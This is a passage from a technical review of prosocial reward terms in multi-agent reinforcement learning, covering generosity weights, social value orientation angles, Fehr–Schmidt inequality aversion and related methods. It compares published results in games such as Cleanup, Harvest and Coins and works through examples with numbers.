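*Self-Referenced Social Preferences* found the same division of labour with a different algorithm. In its five-agent version of Cleanup, agents with a generosity term and access to one another's true rewards collected 1,530 apples, compared with 248 for selfish agents. The two poorest agents did 96 per cent of the cleaning, and the poorest earned nothing. Raising η further would not fix this inequality. That requires a term that responds to the gaps between agents, as inequality aversion does.

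### Generosity as an angle

Psychologists describe how people weigh their own outcomes against others' as a social value orientation, which they express as an angle. McKee, Gemp and colleagues (2020), in *Social Diversity and Social Preferences in Mixed-Motive Reinforcement Learning*, built a training reward from it. The program first turns the current division of rewards into an angle, using the agent's own reward r_i and the average reward of the others:

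$$\theta = \arctan\!\left(\frac{\bar r_{-i}}{r_i}\right).$$

If only the agent earns anything, θ is 0°. If it earns as much as the others do on average, θ is 45°, and if only the others earn, θ is 90°. Each agent has a target angle and pays a penalty for any distance from it, with a weight λ:

$$\text{training reward}_i = r_i - \lambda\,\big|\theta_{\text{target}} - \theta\big|.$$

This differs from adding η times others' rewards, because the angle depends only on proportions. An agent with a 45° target incurs no penalty when everyone earns 1 point, and none when everyone earns 100. Only the task reward distinguishes the two. (The social value orientation in *Self-Referenced Social Preferences* is a different formula, a weighted sum of the agent's own and others' rewards, and so is closer to an ordinary generosity weight.)

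McKee and colleagues trained populations of 30 agents and drew five at random for each episode. Every agent had the same target in uniform populations, while in mixed populations the targets varied around an average, with a standard deviation of 5.6° to 11.3°. The games were Cleanup and HarvestPatch, a form of Harvest in which apples grow in separate patches and an emptied patch never recovers.

| Population | HarvestPatch return | HarvestPatch equality | Cleanup return | Cleanup equality |
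|---|---|---|---|---|
| Uniform, 0° | 588 | 0.90 | −10 | 0.16 |
| Uniform, 45° | 666 | 0.97 | 1 | 0.54 |
| Uniform, 90° | 1,553 | 0.29 | 564 | 0.41 |
| Mixed, average 45° | 764 | 0.95 | 6 | 0.38 |
| Mixed, average 60° | 861 | 0.91 | 319 | 0.64 |
| Mixed, average 75° | 1,168 | 0.76 | 1,939 | 0.87 |

The uniform 90° populations were productive but very unequal, which seems surprising for pure altruists. Even when every agent's target is for the others to earn everything, some agents have to eat the apples. Most agents specialised in supporting the group, and a few specialised in collecting the reward.

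Mixed populations with an average of 75° avoided much of this. In Cleanup they earned more than three times as much as the pure altruists and shared it far more evenly. In HarvestPatch their return was about a quarter lower, but equality was much higher. McKee and colleagues attribute the improvement to diversity, but their design can't separate diversity from the average angle because they never trained a uniform population at 75°. The two kinds of population share only one average, 45°, where mixing made little difference in HarvestPatch (764 against 666, well within the spread between runs) and practically none in Cleanup.

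HarvestPatch provides some more direct evidence that diversity helps. Among mixed populations with a high average angle, those with more varied targets had slightly higher median returns (p = 0.03 for the interaction). The same test found no significant effect in Cleanup.

The angle did change individual behaviour in the intended direction. McKee and colleagues examined one successful mixed population per game over 100 episodes. Agents with higher target angles cleaned more waste and more often left the last apple in a patch alone. They also kept further away from other harvesters and set off for the river while apples were still in view.

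### Exploitation, and generosity with conditions

A selfish partner in a Stag Hunt eventually has its own reasons to hunt, but in a Prisoner's Dilemma it has no such reason to cooperate and can exploit a generous agent indefinitely. With the earlier payoffs, any η above 1/3 makes cooperation the better choice for the generous agent, even against a partner that always defects. Over ten rounds with such a partner, the generous agent earns 0 points and the partner earns 40.

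More training does not correct this, because being exploited can give the agent a higher training return than defecting. At η = 1, the exploited agent's training return is 0 + 40 = 40, whereas defecting in every round would give it only 10 + 10 = 20. Lerer and Peysakhovich's cooperative agents in Coins, which did badly against selfish partners, had the same weakness.

The usual reply is to make generosity depend on how the partner behaves. The simplest such rule, tit-for-tat, cooperates in the first round and then copies the partner's last move.

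| Agent | Partner | Agent's total | Partner's total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always defects | Always defects | 10 | 10 |
| Always cooperates | Always defects | 0 | 40 |
| Tit-for-tat | Always defects | 9 | 13 |
| Tit-for-tat | Always cooperates | 30 | 30 |

The conditional agent loses only one round to a defector. Its partner now earns more by cooperating throughout (30) than by defecting throughout (13), although defecting in the last round alone would earn 31. If the game has no known end, a selfish partner does best by cooperating whenever its discount factor is at least 1/3, far below the 0.99 common in this field. Peysakhovich and Lerer note that Stag Hunts don't need such conditions to make the best outcome stable, because joint hunting is already stable in a single round.

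Conditional generosity is harder to apply when cooperation is a property of a whole policy. Lerer and Peysakhovich's approximate version of tit-for-tat, as *Self-Referenced Social Preferences* describes it, trains a cooperative policy on the sum of all agents' rewards and uses it while the partner cooperates. The agent therefore has to judge whether its partner is cooperating. In Cleanup, an agent eating in the orchard may be a free-rider, or it may have just finished its turn cleaning the river. When two tit-for-tat players meet in the Prisoner's Dilemma, one misread move makes them take turns retaliating, and each averages 2 points a round instead of 3. Some later designs build reciprocity into the training reward instead.

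### Estimating what others earn

Generosity normally requires an agent to observe its partners' rewards, which is easy in a simulator. But *Self-Referenced Social Preferences* (October 2026) argues that outside simulators, cars from rival manufacturers have no reason to disclose their objectives, and people can't see how rewarding an experience is for someone else.

It proposes instead that each agent estimate others' rewards from its own experience. The agent trains a small network to predict its own reward from what it observed, what it did and what it observed next. It then feeds another agent's observations and actions into the same network, which returns the reward the first agent would have expected in that position. If eating an apple has always earned the first agent 1 point, it credits a neighbour that eats an apple with 1 point.

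The designers tried two uses for these estimates. One adds them to the training reward in place of others' true rewards. The other changes the policy update instead of the reward, so that an action gains credit when the other agents' situations turn out better than the agent predicted using its own value estimates. The table gives the results for the generosity term, averaged over eight training runs, with the poorest agent's return in brackets. The paper calls this term "empathetic influence", but the term contains no measure of influence. Escape Room and Clean Up had five agents and Commons Harvest had seven.

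| Training method | Escape Room | Clean Up | Commons Harvest |
|---|---|---|---|
| Task reward only | −0.3 | 248 (5) | 211 (28) |
| Generosity with true rewards | 17.0 | 1,530 (0) | 657 (0.6) |
| Generosity with estimates, in the policy update | 15.7 | 1,286 (83) | 416 (8.5) |
| Generosity with estimates, in the reward | 0.0 | 1,512 (0) | −1,604 (−522) |

In Escape Room, three of the five agents must pull a lever, losing 1 point each, before the other two can leave and collect 10 each, so the best possible total is 17. Agents came close to this total when the estimates were used in the policy update. Adding the estimates to the reward instead achieved nothing, because agents that had never reached the open door had never seen its reward and could not recognise when another agent might receive it.

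In Clean Up, the policy-update version produced 16 per cent fewer apples than agents with access to true rewards, but its poorest agent earned 83 instead of nothing. The two poorest agents still did 89 per cent of the cleaning. Estimation alone can't explain the fairer shares, since the poorest agent earned nothing when the same estimates were used in the reward.

Commons Harvest was the weakest case. Agents in the policy-update version got twice the return of selfish agents and ate their apples about four times later on average, which suggests restraint. Agents with true rewards got an even higher total, but one of the seven took about 560 of the 657 points. The poorest agent was worse off under every version of generosity in the table than among selfish agents. A control that only rescaled each agent's own reward returned 302 points and left its poorest agent with 31. The large fines in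 this game also made rewards hard to estimate, and results varied widely between runs when the reward included those estimates.

These agents don't use others' rewards, but during training they still receive everyone's observations and actions, which is more than a stranger on the road would provide. The policy-update version also performs worse as groups grow, because it averages over all the other agents. In Escape Room, it reached 93 per cent of the best possible return with five agents and 0 per cent with twelve.

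Estimating others' rewards from one's own could also go wrong when agents value things differently. To test this, the researchers made apples worth 2 points to two of the five Clean Up agents. The poorest agent still ended with 101 points in the policy-update version, compared with 1 point when agents had the true rewards. However, even the agents that could see the difference in value did not act on it, so the experiment could not show how much harm ignoring such a difference might do.

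## Penalising unequal outcomes

Generosity raised the total in Cleanup but left some agents with nothing. Inequality aversion puts the gaps between agents directly into the training reward.

### The Fehr–Schmidt formula

When two people bargain over money they usually split it fairly evenly, yet people accept very lopsided results in competitive markets. Fehr and Schmidt, in *A Theory of Fairness, Competition, and Cooperation*, argued that a dislike of unequal outcomes could account for both, as long as some people have it and others are purely selfish. For person i in a group of N, with payoff r_i,

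$$U_i = r_i - \frac{a}{N-1}\sum_{j\neq i}\max(r_j - r_i,\,0) - \frac{b}{N-1}\sum_{j\neq i}\max(r_i - r_j,\,0).$$

The first sum adds up how far i is behind each person who earns more, and the second how far i is ahead of each person who earns less. Dividing by N − 1 turns the sums into averages over everyone else, so the penalties, unlike the generosity term, don't grow with group size.

Suppose agents A, B and C earn 10, 6 and 2. B is 4 behind A and 4 ahead of C, so averaged over the other two agents, its shortfall and its lead are both 2.

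| Agent | Payoff | Average shortfall | Average lead | Utility at a = 0.5, b = 0.3 | Utility at a = 5, b = 0.05 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 10 | 0 | 6 | 8.2 | 9.7 |
| B | 6 | 2 | 2 | 4.4 | −4.1 |
| C | 2 | 6 | 0 | −1.0 | −28.0 |

The first pair of weights is close to the human average. Nunnari and Pozzi (2022), in *Meta-Analysis of Distributional Preferences Estimates*, pooled 289 estimates from 40 articles and found mean weights of 0.467 for being behind and 0.331 for being ahead. The second pair worked best for Hughes and colleagues with artificial agents. If all three agents earned 6, each would have a utility of 6 under either pair. Each agent is penalised only for gaps between its own reward and others', so B loses nothing over the 8-point gap between A and C.

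With two players, a person who is ahead and has b = 0.5 is indifferent between keeping a dollar and giving it to the other. At b = 1, that person would throw a dollar away to reduce the lead, which Fehr and Schmidt thought implausible, so they kept b below 1. They assumed that a is at least as large as b and set no upper limit on it. Someone who is behind will give up a dollar if that reduces the other person's payoff by at least (1 + a)/a dollars, or $1.25 at a = 4, and they thought some people have weights that high.

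### Comparing agents during a game

In Cleanup or Harvest, the formula can't simply compare rewards step by step. Two agents that take turns eating would look unequal at every step, even though they share the apples perfectly. Hughes and colleagues therefore gave each agent a running score that adds new rewards and lets old ones fade:

$$e_i^{t} = \gamma\lambda\, e_i^{t-1} + r_i^{t}.$$

γ is the usual discount factor, and λ is a second number below 1 that controls how quickly past rewards lose weight. The penalties compare these smoothed scores, while the task reward is unchanged. Every agent can see everyone's smoothed score at every step.

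Smoothing changes the effect of a weight. If γλ = 0.9, an apple adds 1 to the eater's smoothed score at the first step, 0.9 at the next, then 0.81, and so on, for a total of about 10. The penalty applies at each step, so with b = 0.05, an agent that stays ahead of everyone loses about half a point for each apple it eats. The general formula for this loss is b/(1 − γλ). A weight of 0.05 is therefore stronger than a direct comparison with the human average of 0.331 suggests. The ratio between the two weights is a fairer comparison because smoothing affects both equally. It is 100 to 1 for the artificial agents and about 1.4 to 1 for people.

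A smoothed score also counts only the rewards an agent has already earned. An agent that has just cleaned the river looks poor, even though apples will soon grow for it. *Self-Referenced Social Preferences* therefore adds an estimate of future rewards to each score. The agent uses its own value estimate to judge what it could expect to earn in the other agent's position. In that paper, inequality aversion worked best with this addition. In Clean Up, agents that estimated others' rewards produced more than agents that saw the true ones, and the worst-off agent earned more than twice as much.

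Estimated rewards can hide inequality because the penalty treats leads and shortfalls separately. Suppose an agent always earns 1 while its neighbour earns 0 or 2 with equal chance. The neighbour's predicted reward is 1, so the estimated inequality is zero, even though their actual rewards differ by 1 every time.

### Restraint in Cleanup, fines in Harvest

The penalty for being ahead acts on the agent that defects. An agent that eats apples in the orchard while others clean gets ahead of them, and it is penalised as it collects the apples. Hughes and colleagues describe this as an early warning, since the agent no longer has to connect its free-riding with a shortage of apples hundreds of steps later.

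They support it with a simple calculation, which also works with the exact formula. Suppose that in the short run a defector earns d and a cooperator earns less, c, and that x of the other N − 1 agents cooperate. The defector is d − c ahead of each of those x agents, so defecting is worth

$$d - b\,\frac{x}{N-1}\,(d-c).$$

This falls below c only if b × x/(N − 1) is greater than 1. Guilt therefore deters defection only when enough others already cooperate and b is above 1, which is higher than Fehr and Schmidt allowed for people. Smoothing can compensate for a smaller b, since a b of 0.05 adds up to more than 1 once γλ is above 0.95.

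The penalty for being behind works indirectly, by giving agents a reason to punish. Suppose agent C from the table has a = 5 and no penalty for being ahead. If it hits A with the fining beam, C loses 1 point and A loses 50, leaving C with 1, B with 6 and A with −40. C's training reward rises from −28 to −11.5, because only B is still ahead of it. The group's total falls from 18 to −33.

Hughes and colleagues tested the two penalties separately in groups of five.

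| Penalty | Cleanup | Harvest |
|---|---|---|
| For being ahead (b) | Large improvement when all five agents had it | Small improvement when all five had it |
| For being behind (a) | No improvement | Much larger improvement, even when only one of the five had it |

In Cleanup, an agent that is ahead can quickly shrink its lead by cleaning, because cleaning grows apples for the others. In groups of five such agents, two came to clean large amounts of waste consistently. Fining a free-rider did not help in the same way, because a fine doesn't make cleaning more attractive.

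In Harvest, where agents need to hold back, the penalty for being ahead guided them poorly. Who is ahead at a given moment depends on where the apples are, which keeps changing. A fine, by contrast, can penalise an over-harvester at the right time and place. Avoiding the agent that hands out fines may also mean leaving apples uneaten.

The timing of the penalties mattered in both games. In Cleanup, the penalty for being ahead no longer helped when the researchers delivered it some time after the inequality occurred. In Harvest, agents learned to police effectively only when the penalty for being behind coincided with over-consumption. This is good evidence for the early-warning explanation, because the delay changed when the penalties arrived but not their size.

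Both methods have serious drawbacks. In Harvest, the agents preserved the apples but lost huge amounts of reward to fines, so they benefited less than the increase in apples eaten suggests. The penalty for being ahead avoids those losses but leaves agents open to exploitation. A conference reviewer asked whether it was a bad idea for a designer who controls only some of the agents, and Hughes and colleagues concede in the published version that these "guilty" agents are quite exploitable. The penalty also works only if most of the group has it, which again suggests that it is a poor choice for such a designer.

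Simple two-player tests isolate the two motives from any dilemma about shared resources. Agents penalised for being ahead pressed a button that sent their own uneaten apples to the other player. Agents penalised for being behind pressed a button that destroyed a richer player's apples, at no gain to themselves. Selfish agents pressed neither button. The penalty falls equally whether a poorer agent catches up or a richer one loses, so a designer who wants only poorer agents to catch up has to use another term in the reward or change the rules of the game.

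### Generosity and fairness in one formula

A generosity term supplies a reason to raise others' earnings. *Integrated Altruistic and Fairness Preference Induces Advanced Mutual Cooperation* joins it to a concern for equality in a utility called AFP, which contains no influence term. For two agents with positive returns,

$$u = \big(s\,R_{\text{own}}^{\rho} + (1-s)\,R_{\text{partner}}^{\rho}\big)^{1/\rho}.$$

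s is the share of weight on the agent's own return. At ρ = 1 the formula is a weighted sum, equivalent to a generosity weight η of (1 − s)/s. As ρ falls below 1, a point becomes worth more when it goes to the poorer agent, and when ρ is very negative only the lower of the two returns matters. (In the formula, ρ = 1 is the setting with no concern for inequality, although the paper gives it as ρ = 0.) For larger groups, the formula adds a weighted term for each agent. For negative returns, it applies the same calculation to the losses and subtracts the result.

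In Cleanup, the designers chose s = 0.3 and ρ = 0.2. Setting s to 0.3 gives an η of about 2.3, so a partner's point counts for more than twice as much as one of the agent's own. The table shows how such an agent would value different splits of 50 points.

| Own return | Partner's return | Utility without fairness (ρ = 1) | Utility with fairness (ρ = 0.2) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 25 | 25 | 25.0 | 25.0 |
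| 10 | 40 | 31.0 | 27.4 |
| 0 | 50 | 35.0 | 8.4 |
| 40 | 10 | 19.0 | 15.8 |
| 50 | 0 | 15.0 | 0.1 |

Without the fairness exponent, the agent does best by keeping nothing. With it, the best split gives the agent about 13 points and its partner 37. It therefore does more to rule out extreme splits than to enforce equality, and it would still let a selfish partner take most of the apples.

Hughes and colleagues compare what agents have earned so far, while AFP applies its formula to the returns from the current step onwards. AFP's designers expected this to help where rewards are noisy.

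They compared AFP with three baselines: agents trained on their own reward, agents trained on the average reward of the pair, and inequality-averse agents. All used A2C, a close relative of A3C. Cleanup had two agents and a cleaning beam that failed half the time. They ran training ten times for each method, and counted an agent as a cleaner if it used the beam at least 50 times per 1,000-step episode.

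| Training reward | Cleanup: collective return per step | Cleanup: runs in which both cleaned | Harvest: collective return per step | Harvest: equality |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AFP | 0.31 | 9 of 10 | 0.72 | 0.96 |
| Average of both rewards | 0.18 | 0 of 10 | 0.58 | 0.88 |
| Own reward | 0.12 | 0 of 10 | 0.49 | 0.99 |
| Inequality aversion | 0.14 | 2 of 10 | 0.43 | 0.93 |

In Cleanup, equality was 0.77 for AFP, 0.60 for inequality aversion and 0.34 for agents trained on their own reward. These figures use a version of the measure that runs from 0 to 1 even with two agents. By the definition given earlier, they would be about 0.89, 0.80 and 0.67. Pairs trained on their average reward cleaned almost as much as AFP pairs but collected far fewer apples, because one agent did all the cleaning and the other did all the eating. AFP's advantage shrank when the beam worked reliably, with both agents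 cleaning in six of the ten AFP runs and three of the inequality-averse runs.

Experiments that varied one coefficient at a time show what each part of AFP contributed. In Cleanup, lowering s, the weight on the agent's own return, increased total cleaning. At very low values of s, though, equality fell sharply and the agents divided the work unevenly. Lowering ρ had almost no effect on total cleaning but spread both the work and the apples more evenly.

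In Harvest, generosity accounted for most of the improvement. Lowering s stopped the pair from depleting the apples, while changing ρ between 1 and −1 made no significant difference in a group of five. Only an extreme value of −10 helped, and only partly. Equality was high with every method, and highest among the selfish agents, so a fairness term had little inequality to correct.

The comparison with inequality aversion is less convincing. The paper reports a search for AFP's coefficients but gives no penalty weights for the inequality-averse agents, and the Harvest comparison used a single random seed. That comparison also had only two agents, so it provides little evidence about inequality aversion in groups of five, where it had worked before. AFP agents rarely punished free-riders, which the designers consider a limitation, and played only with partners trained in the same way.

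### When agents differ in pay or ability

Equal earnings made sense as a target in Fehr and Schmidt's setting, because people enter a laboratory as equals and receive their roles at random. When agents differ from the start, a gap in earnings no longer shows who defected, because an agent that earns less per apple falls behind even if everyone behaves identically.

*Fairness over Equality* (Demir, Aydın and colleagues, 2026) illustrates this with a Prisoner's Dilemma in which prisoner 2 has an earlier conviction that adds five years to any sentence. The payoffs are years in prison, written as negative numbers.

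| Outcome | Prisoner 1 | Prisoner 2 | Positions within their own ranges |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both cooperate | −1 | −6 | 0.67, 0.67 |
| Only prisoner 2 defects | −3 | −5 | 0, 1 |
| Only prisoner 1 defects | 0 | −8 | 1, 0 |
| Both defect | −2 | −7 | 0.33, 0.33 |

Prisoner 2 is behind in every row. If it betrays a cooperating partner, it saves a year and also narrows the gap from 5 to 2, so a penalty for being behind would add 3a to the reward for betrayal. The last column fixes this by showing where each payoff falls between the best and worst that prisoner could get. Mutual cooperation now counts as an equal outcome and the betrayer comes out ahead, so the penalty for being ahead discourages betrayal as intended.

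For games played over time, Demir and colleagues apply the same correction to the smoothed scores:

$$\text{rescaled score}_i = \frac{e_i^{t} - L_i}{H_i - L_i},$$

where L_i and H_i are the lowest and highest scores that agent i has had so far. They also multiply both penalty weights by a number for each type of agent, so that they can hold an agent with more effect on the environment to a stricter standard. Finally, agents no longer see everyone's score all the time. They read the scores of agents in view and pass on what they last heard about the rest. This removes the need for a central source of information, but it still relies on agents reporting their scores truthfully.

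The tests used Coins with two agents and Harvest with ten, in the version with the removal beam. In one pair of tests, some agents earned 0.5 points per coin or apple and others earned 1.5. The penalties in Coins scaled in the same way, so the agent earning 1.5 lost 3 points when its partner took one of its coins, and the other lost 1. A second pair of tests kept rewards equal but changed the effects of some agents' actions. Half the Harvest agents had a wider beam. In Coins, when one of the two agents, always the same one, took a coin of its partner's colour, only coins of its own colour appeared for the next 25 steps. For each test, the researchers checked that defecting still earned more than cooperating, and ran ten trials of each method.

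Ordinary inequality aversion worked badly in Harvest when agents received unequal rewards. The low-reward agents received such heavy penalties for being behind that they stopped moving, and the high-reward agents collected the remaining apples. The harvest looked sustainable only because half the group was inactive. With the angle-based reward from the previous section, its target set to equal earnings, both types fired equally often, but the high-reward agents spent more time out of play. This suggests that the low-reward agents were aiming at them, since removing a high-reward agent narrows the gap even if that agent was cooperating.

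With the corrected versions, both types of agent harvested, and the difference in time out of play disappeared. In Coins with unequal pay, selfish agents took every coin and averaged zero reward. Ordinary inequality aversion produced some cooperation, though less from the high-paid agent. The corrected version taught both agents to take only their own coins. The corrections also sped up cooperation in Coins when the agents' actions had different effects. In the wide-beam Harvest, they closed a gap between the two types that ordinary inequality aversion had widened.

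The researchers did not test the rescaling, the agent-specific weights and the local information separately, so the improvement can't be credited to the fairer comparison alone. The agent-specific multipliers were large, between 4 and 13.5 in Coins, and a designer has to choose them in advance.

The rescaling also has a weakness in principle, because it uses the scores an agent has had rather than those it could have had. If a cleaner has never eaten more than one apple in a short time, one apple puts it at the top of its own range, level with an orchard agent at its peak. The formula would therefore treat an agent that has been exploited the same as one that lacks ability.

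### Choosing the weights

Designers usually find weights by trying many and keeping the best, and the results differ between games. Demir and colleagues settled on a = 3 and b = 0.05 for Harvest, but a = 0.05 and b = 0.1 for Coins. The best weight for being behind, a, was 60 times larger in Harvest than in Coins. In Coins it was also smaller than b, contrary to what Fehr and Schmidt assumed about people.

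Mehta and Shah (2026), in *Calibrating Artificial Guilt*, tried to derive the weight from human data instead. They used records of 40 people who had chosen between a safe payment and a 50/50 lottery while in a brain scanner. In some rounds the choice affected only the participant, in others it also affected a partner, and in the rest the partner chose for both. Every few rounds, participants rated their happiness from 0 to 100. The researchers estimated how much more a partner's bad result lowered a participant's happiness when the participant had made the choice than when the partner had. They used this difference, 1.118, as the guilt weight. Despite the word "neurally" in the paper's subtitle, the calculation used only choices, outcomes and ratings, not brain measurements.

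They then trained two agents on a similar lottery game, in which the agents took turns choosing over 20 rounds per episode. If the chooser picked the lottery and its partner got the low result, the chooser's reward fell by the weight times the gap between that result and the lottery's average. This penalty represents guilt about causing a bad outcome, so unlike the Fehr–Schmidt penalty, it doesn't depend on who earned more.

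| Guilt weight | Share of safe choices |
|---|---|
| 0 | 10% |
| 0.5 | 15% |
| 1 | 40% |
| 1.118 (from human data) | 46% |
| People in the same situation | 48% |

The match with people is close, but it is weak evidence for the weight. The estimate had a standard error of 7.39, so its 95 per cent confidence interval runs from about −13 to 16 and includes all the other weights in the table. The effect was small (a standardised difference of 0.21) and not statistically significant (p = 0.44). Mehta and Shah acknowledge this and treat the number as a starting assumption.

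The units also don't match. The estimate is in happiness points per bad outcome, while the agents' penalty is in lost reward per point of shortfall. The method doesn't convert one into the other, so the same feelings reported on a happiness scale from 0 to 10 would have given a weight of about 0.11. Because safe choices increased steadily with the weight, some value was bound to produce the human rate. Each weight also had only one training run, so the small difference between 1 and 1.118 is hard to interpret.

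A better estimate would need far more data and a way to express guilt in the same units as the reward. It would still come from a game of single decisions with immediate results. Mehta and Shah limit their claim to environments that closely match the human task, which leaves out games like Cleanup, where the harm from free-riding builds up over hundreds of steps.

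## Combining influence, generosity and inequality aversion in one reward

For agent k in a group of N, the full mixed reward is

$$r_k + w\,c_k + \eta\sum_{j\neq k} r_j - \frac{a}{N-1}\sum_{j\neq k}\max(r_j-r_k,\,0) - \frac{b}{N-1}\sum_{j\neq k}\max(r_k-r_j,\,0).$$

Here r is an agent's task reward and c_k is agent k's influence reward. In games that last many steps, the two penalties would compare smoothed scores instead of single rewards.

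The influence and generosity terms grow with the number of partners, but the inequality penalties don't, so weights tuned on pairs of agents are unlikely to suit a group of five.

With two agents, the prosocial terms also overlap. Leaving out influence, k's training reward comes to

$$\text{ahead: } (1-b)\,r_k + (\eta+b)\,r_j, \qquad \text{behind: } (1+a)\,r_k + (\eta-a)\,r_j.$$

The penalty for being ahead works like extra generosity towards a poorer partner, while the penalty for being behind counteracts generosity towards a richer one. If the penalty for being behind, a, is larger than the generosity weight, η, the agent gains when a richer partner loses. Copying weights from separate experiments is therefore risky. Jaques and colleagues got their best results with a generosity weight of 0.85, and Hughes and colleagues got theirs with a penalty of 5 for being behind. Together, these weights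 would reduce the agent's reward by 4.15 for each point a richer partner earns.

A non-exhaustive literature search found no agent trained on causal influence together with generosity or inequality aversion. Evidence on the full reward is therefore limited to calculations and experiments with related designs.

### A worked example

Suppose agent k stands at a gate between its partner and some apples. It can open the gate, block it or do nothing, and it currently does each a third of the time.

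| k's action | Chance that the partner gathers | k's payoff | Partner's payoff | Influence reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Open | 0.9 | 1 | 3 | 0.368 |
| Block | 0.1 | 2 | 0 | 0.368 |
| Do nothing | 0.5 | 1.5 | 1.5 | 0 |

On average the partner gathers half the time. Opening raises that chance to 0.9 and earns an influence reward of 0.368 nats (units of information based on natural logarithms), as in the earlier Cleanup calculation. Blocking lowers the chance to 0.1 and earns the same reward. Doing nothing leaves it at 0.5 and earns no influence reward.

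The next table shows what each action is worth to k under different training rewards, with w = 1 wherever the reward includes influence.

| Training reward | Open | Block | Do nothing | Best choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Task reward only | 1.000 | 2.000 | 1.500 | Block |
| With influence | 1.368 | 2.368 | 1.500 | Block |
| With influence and η = 0.5 | 2.868 | 2.368 | 2.250 | Open |
| With influence and a = b = 0.5 | 0.368 | 1.368 | 1.500 | Do nothing |
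| All terms, η = 0.5 | 1.868 | 1.368 | 2.250 | Do nothing |
| All terms, η = 0.9 | 3.068 | 1.368 | 2.850 | Open |
| η = 0.9 and a = b = 0.5, no influence | 2.700 | 1.000 | 2.850 | Do nothing |

The influence reward adds the same amount to opening and blocking, so it makes both more attractive than doing nothing but doesn't help the agent choose between them. Generosity separates them, because opening gives the partner 3 points and blocking gives it none. In the third row, where η = 0.5, generosity would lead the agent to open the gate even without the influence reward, by 2.5 to 2.25.

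The inequality penalties take 1 point from opening and 1 from blocking, since both leave a gap of 2 points. They favour doing nothing, which splits the payoffs equally but yields 3 points in total, against 4 for opening. Two conditions summarise the conflict:

- Opening beats blocking if 3η > 1 + 2a − 2b.
- Opening beats doing nothing if 0.368w + 1.5η > 0.5 + 2a.

At a = 0.5 and without influence, the agent prefers opening to doing nothing only if η is above 1. At w = 1, this threshold falls to 0.755. The influence bonus thus makes up for some missing generosity, so a less generous agent accepts a split in which it gets 1 point out of 4. Whether that is an improvement depends on how much the designer values equality, which the influence term does not reflect.

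Opening and blocking earn the same influence reward only because the example is symmetrical. If opening raised the partner's chance of gathering to just 0.7, with the payoffs unchanged, blocking would earn 0.270 nats and opening 0.145. With all the reward terms included and η = 0.9, the agent would then do nothing when w is below about 1.1, open the gate when w is between 1.1 and 13.6, and block it when w is higher. Harmful actions may well earn more influence reward in practice too, because stopping someone who is already busy changes their behaviour more than encouraging them does.

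Even in the symmetrical example, the influence values in the table hold only while the agent takes all three actions equally often. If the agent learned to open the gate every time, and the partner kept responding in the same way, opening would earn no influence reward and would be worth 2.700. Doing nothing would now be unusual, so it would earn 0.511 nats of influence and be worth 3.361 in total. Blocking would also be worth more than opening, at 2.758. Learning would therefore push the agent away from always opening. Opening and doing nothing become equally rewarding only when the agent opens the gate about one time in three.

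A designer who wants the gate open every time should therefore rely on the prosocial weights. Lowering a from 0.5 to 0.4 is enough, because even without any influence reward, opening the gate is then worth 2.9, compared with 2.85 for doing nothing.

Influence might still make learning easier, which a payoff table can't show. In policy-gradient methods, the variance of the updates grows with the number of agents. Jaques and colleagues argue that influence can reduce this variance, because an agent's learning signal is less noisy when its partners' actions depend on its own. Generosity can increase the variance.

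### Alternatives to a fixed sum

Designers have several alternatives to a fixed weighted sum, in which a large enough influence bonus can outweigh harm to the partner.

One option is to change the weights during training. Jaques and colleagues raised the influence weight over 20 to 350 million steps, which sometimes delayed the improvement in scores. A gradual start makes sense because an untrained partner's responses mean little. With the prosocial weights from the last row of the table, the gate agent would at first learn to do nothing. It would switch to opening the gate once w passed 0.41, provided it still tried opening it occasionally. But this schedule makes the reward for varied behaviour strongest at the end of training, when the designer probably wants consistency. Fading out the influence term would remove that problem, but the agent would go back to doing nothing.

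Another option is to reward influence only when the partner gains. At the gate, blocking would then earn no influence reward. Without generosity, the agent would still block at w = 1, because it gets 2 points for blocking and 1.368 for opening. It would open only at w above 2.72. If the agent lost as much reward for harmful influence as it gained for helpful influence, a weight of 1.36 would be enough. Reciprocators extend this idea. They receive extra reward for returning what a partner's actions did to them, so their reward depends on the partner's past behaviour.

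A designer can also keep the terms separate within one agent, as Jaques and colleagues did in their message experiments. For example, the task and prosocial terms could train the agent's movement, while the influence term trains its messages. The agent would then have no incentive to block a gate just to get a reaction. But influence would no longer reward it for opening the gate either, so with the weights in the last row it would do nothing. It could still use its messages to mislead or threaten.

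A designer can also give the motives to different agents, as in the experiments that split groups into influencers and responders. Hughes and colleagues' results suggest how a designer might divide the prosocial motives, since the penalty for being ahead worked only when most of the group had it, while the penalty for being behind worked with a single agent. But an influencer with no prosocial term in its reward has no reason to avoid exploiting generous partners, and partners who are generous enough will accept the losses.

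### Measuring contribution instead of rewarding influence

The closest design to a combination of influence and inequality aversion is EMuReL, the method that Alamiyan-Harandi and Ramazi compared with influence agents. It multiplies the two ideas instead of adding them. Before agent k compares smoothed scores, it scales each partner's score by that partner's "environmental impact", a number d between 0 and 1. The intrinsic reward becomes

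$$-\frac{a}{N-1}\sum_{j\neq k}\max(d_{kj}e_j-e_k,\,0)-\frac{b}{N-1}\sum_{j\neq k}\max(e_k-d_{kj}e_j,\,0).$$

To estimate d, agent k uses a neural network to predict the main features of its next observation from what all the agents just did. It then repeats the prediction with partner j left out. The more the two predictions differ, the larger j's impact. An agent that clears waste changes the river and later the orchard, while one that only walks around changes almost nothing.

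The results below come from untuned agents. The EMuReL and inequality-averse agents had only the penalty for being ahead. The Cleanup figures are averages over 13 runs, after the researchers dropped the best and worst of 15. The Harvest figures are averages over five runs.

| Training reward | Cleanup (PPO) | Harvest (A3C) |
|---|---|---|
| Task reward only | 484.4 | 622.2 |
| Inequality aversion | 431.7 | 494.7 |
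| Influence | 554.2 | 475.5 |
| EMuReL | 663.2 | 685.5 |

EMuReL did best in both games, and ordinary inequality aversion did worse than no social reward. But it isn't clear that EMuReL succeeds by crediting agents for their contributions. A partner that cleans and eats nothing has a score of zero, which stays zero when multiplied by its impact, however large. The formula also penalises agents whose scores are equal. If every agent has a score of 6 and an impact of 0.5, each is penalised as though it were 3 points ahead. Some of the improvement may therefore come from a general penalty on recent eating, which would encourage restraint regardless of which agents had cleaned.

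In recordings of trained Cleanup agents, one agent still did all the cleaning, picking apples on its way back from the river, while the others stayed in the orchard. EMuReL also doesn't reward agents for influencing a partner's actions, so its results can't show what happens when an agent seeks both influence and fairness.

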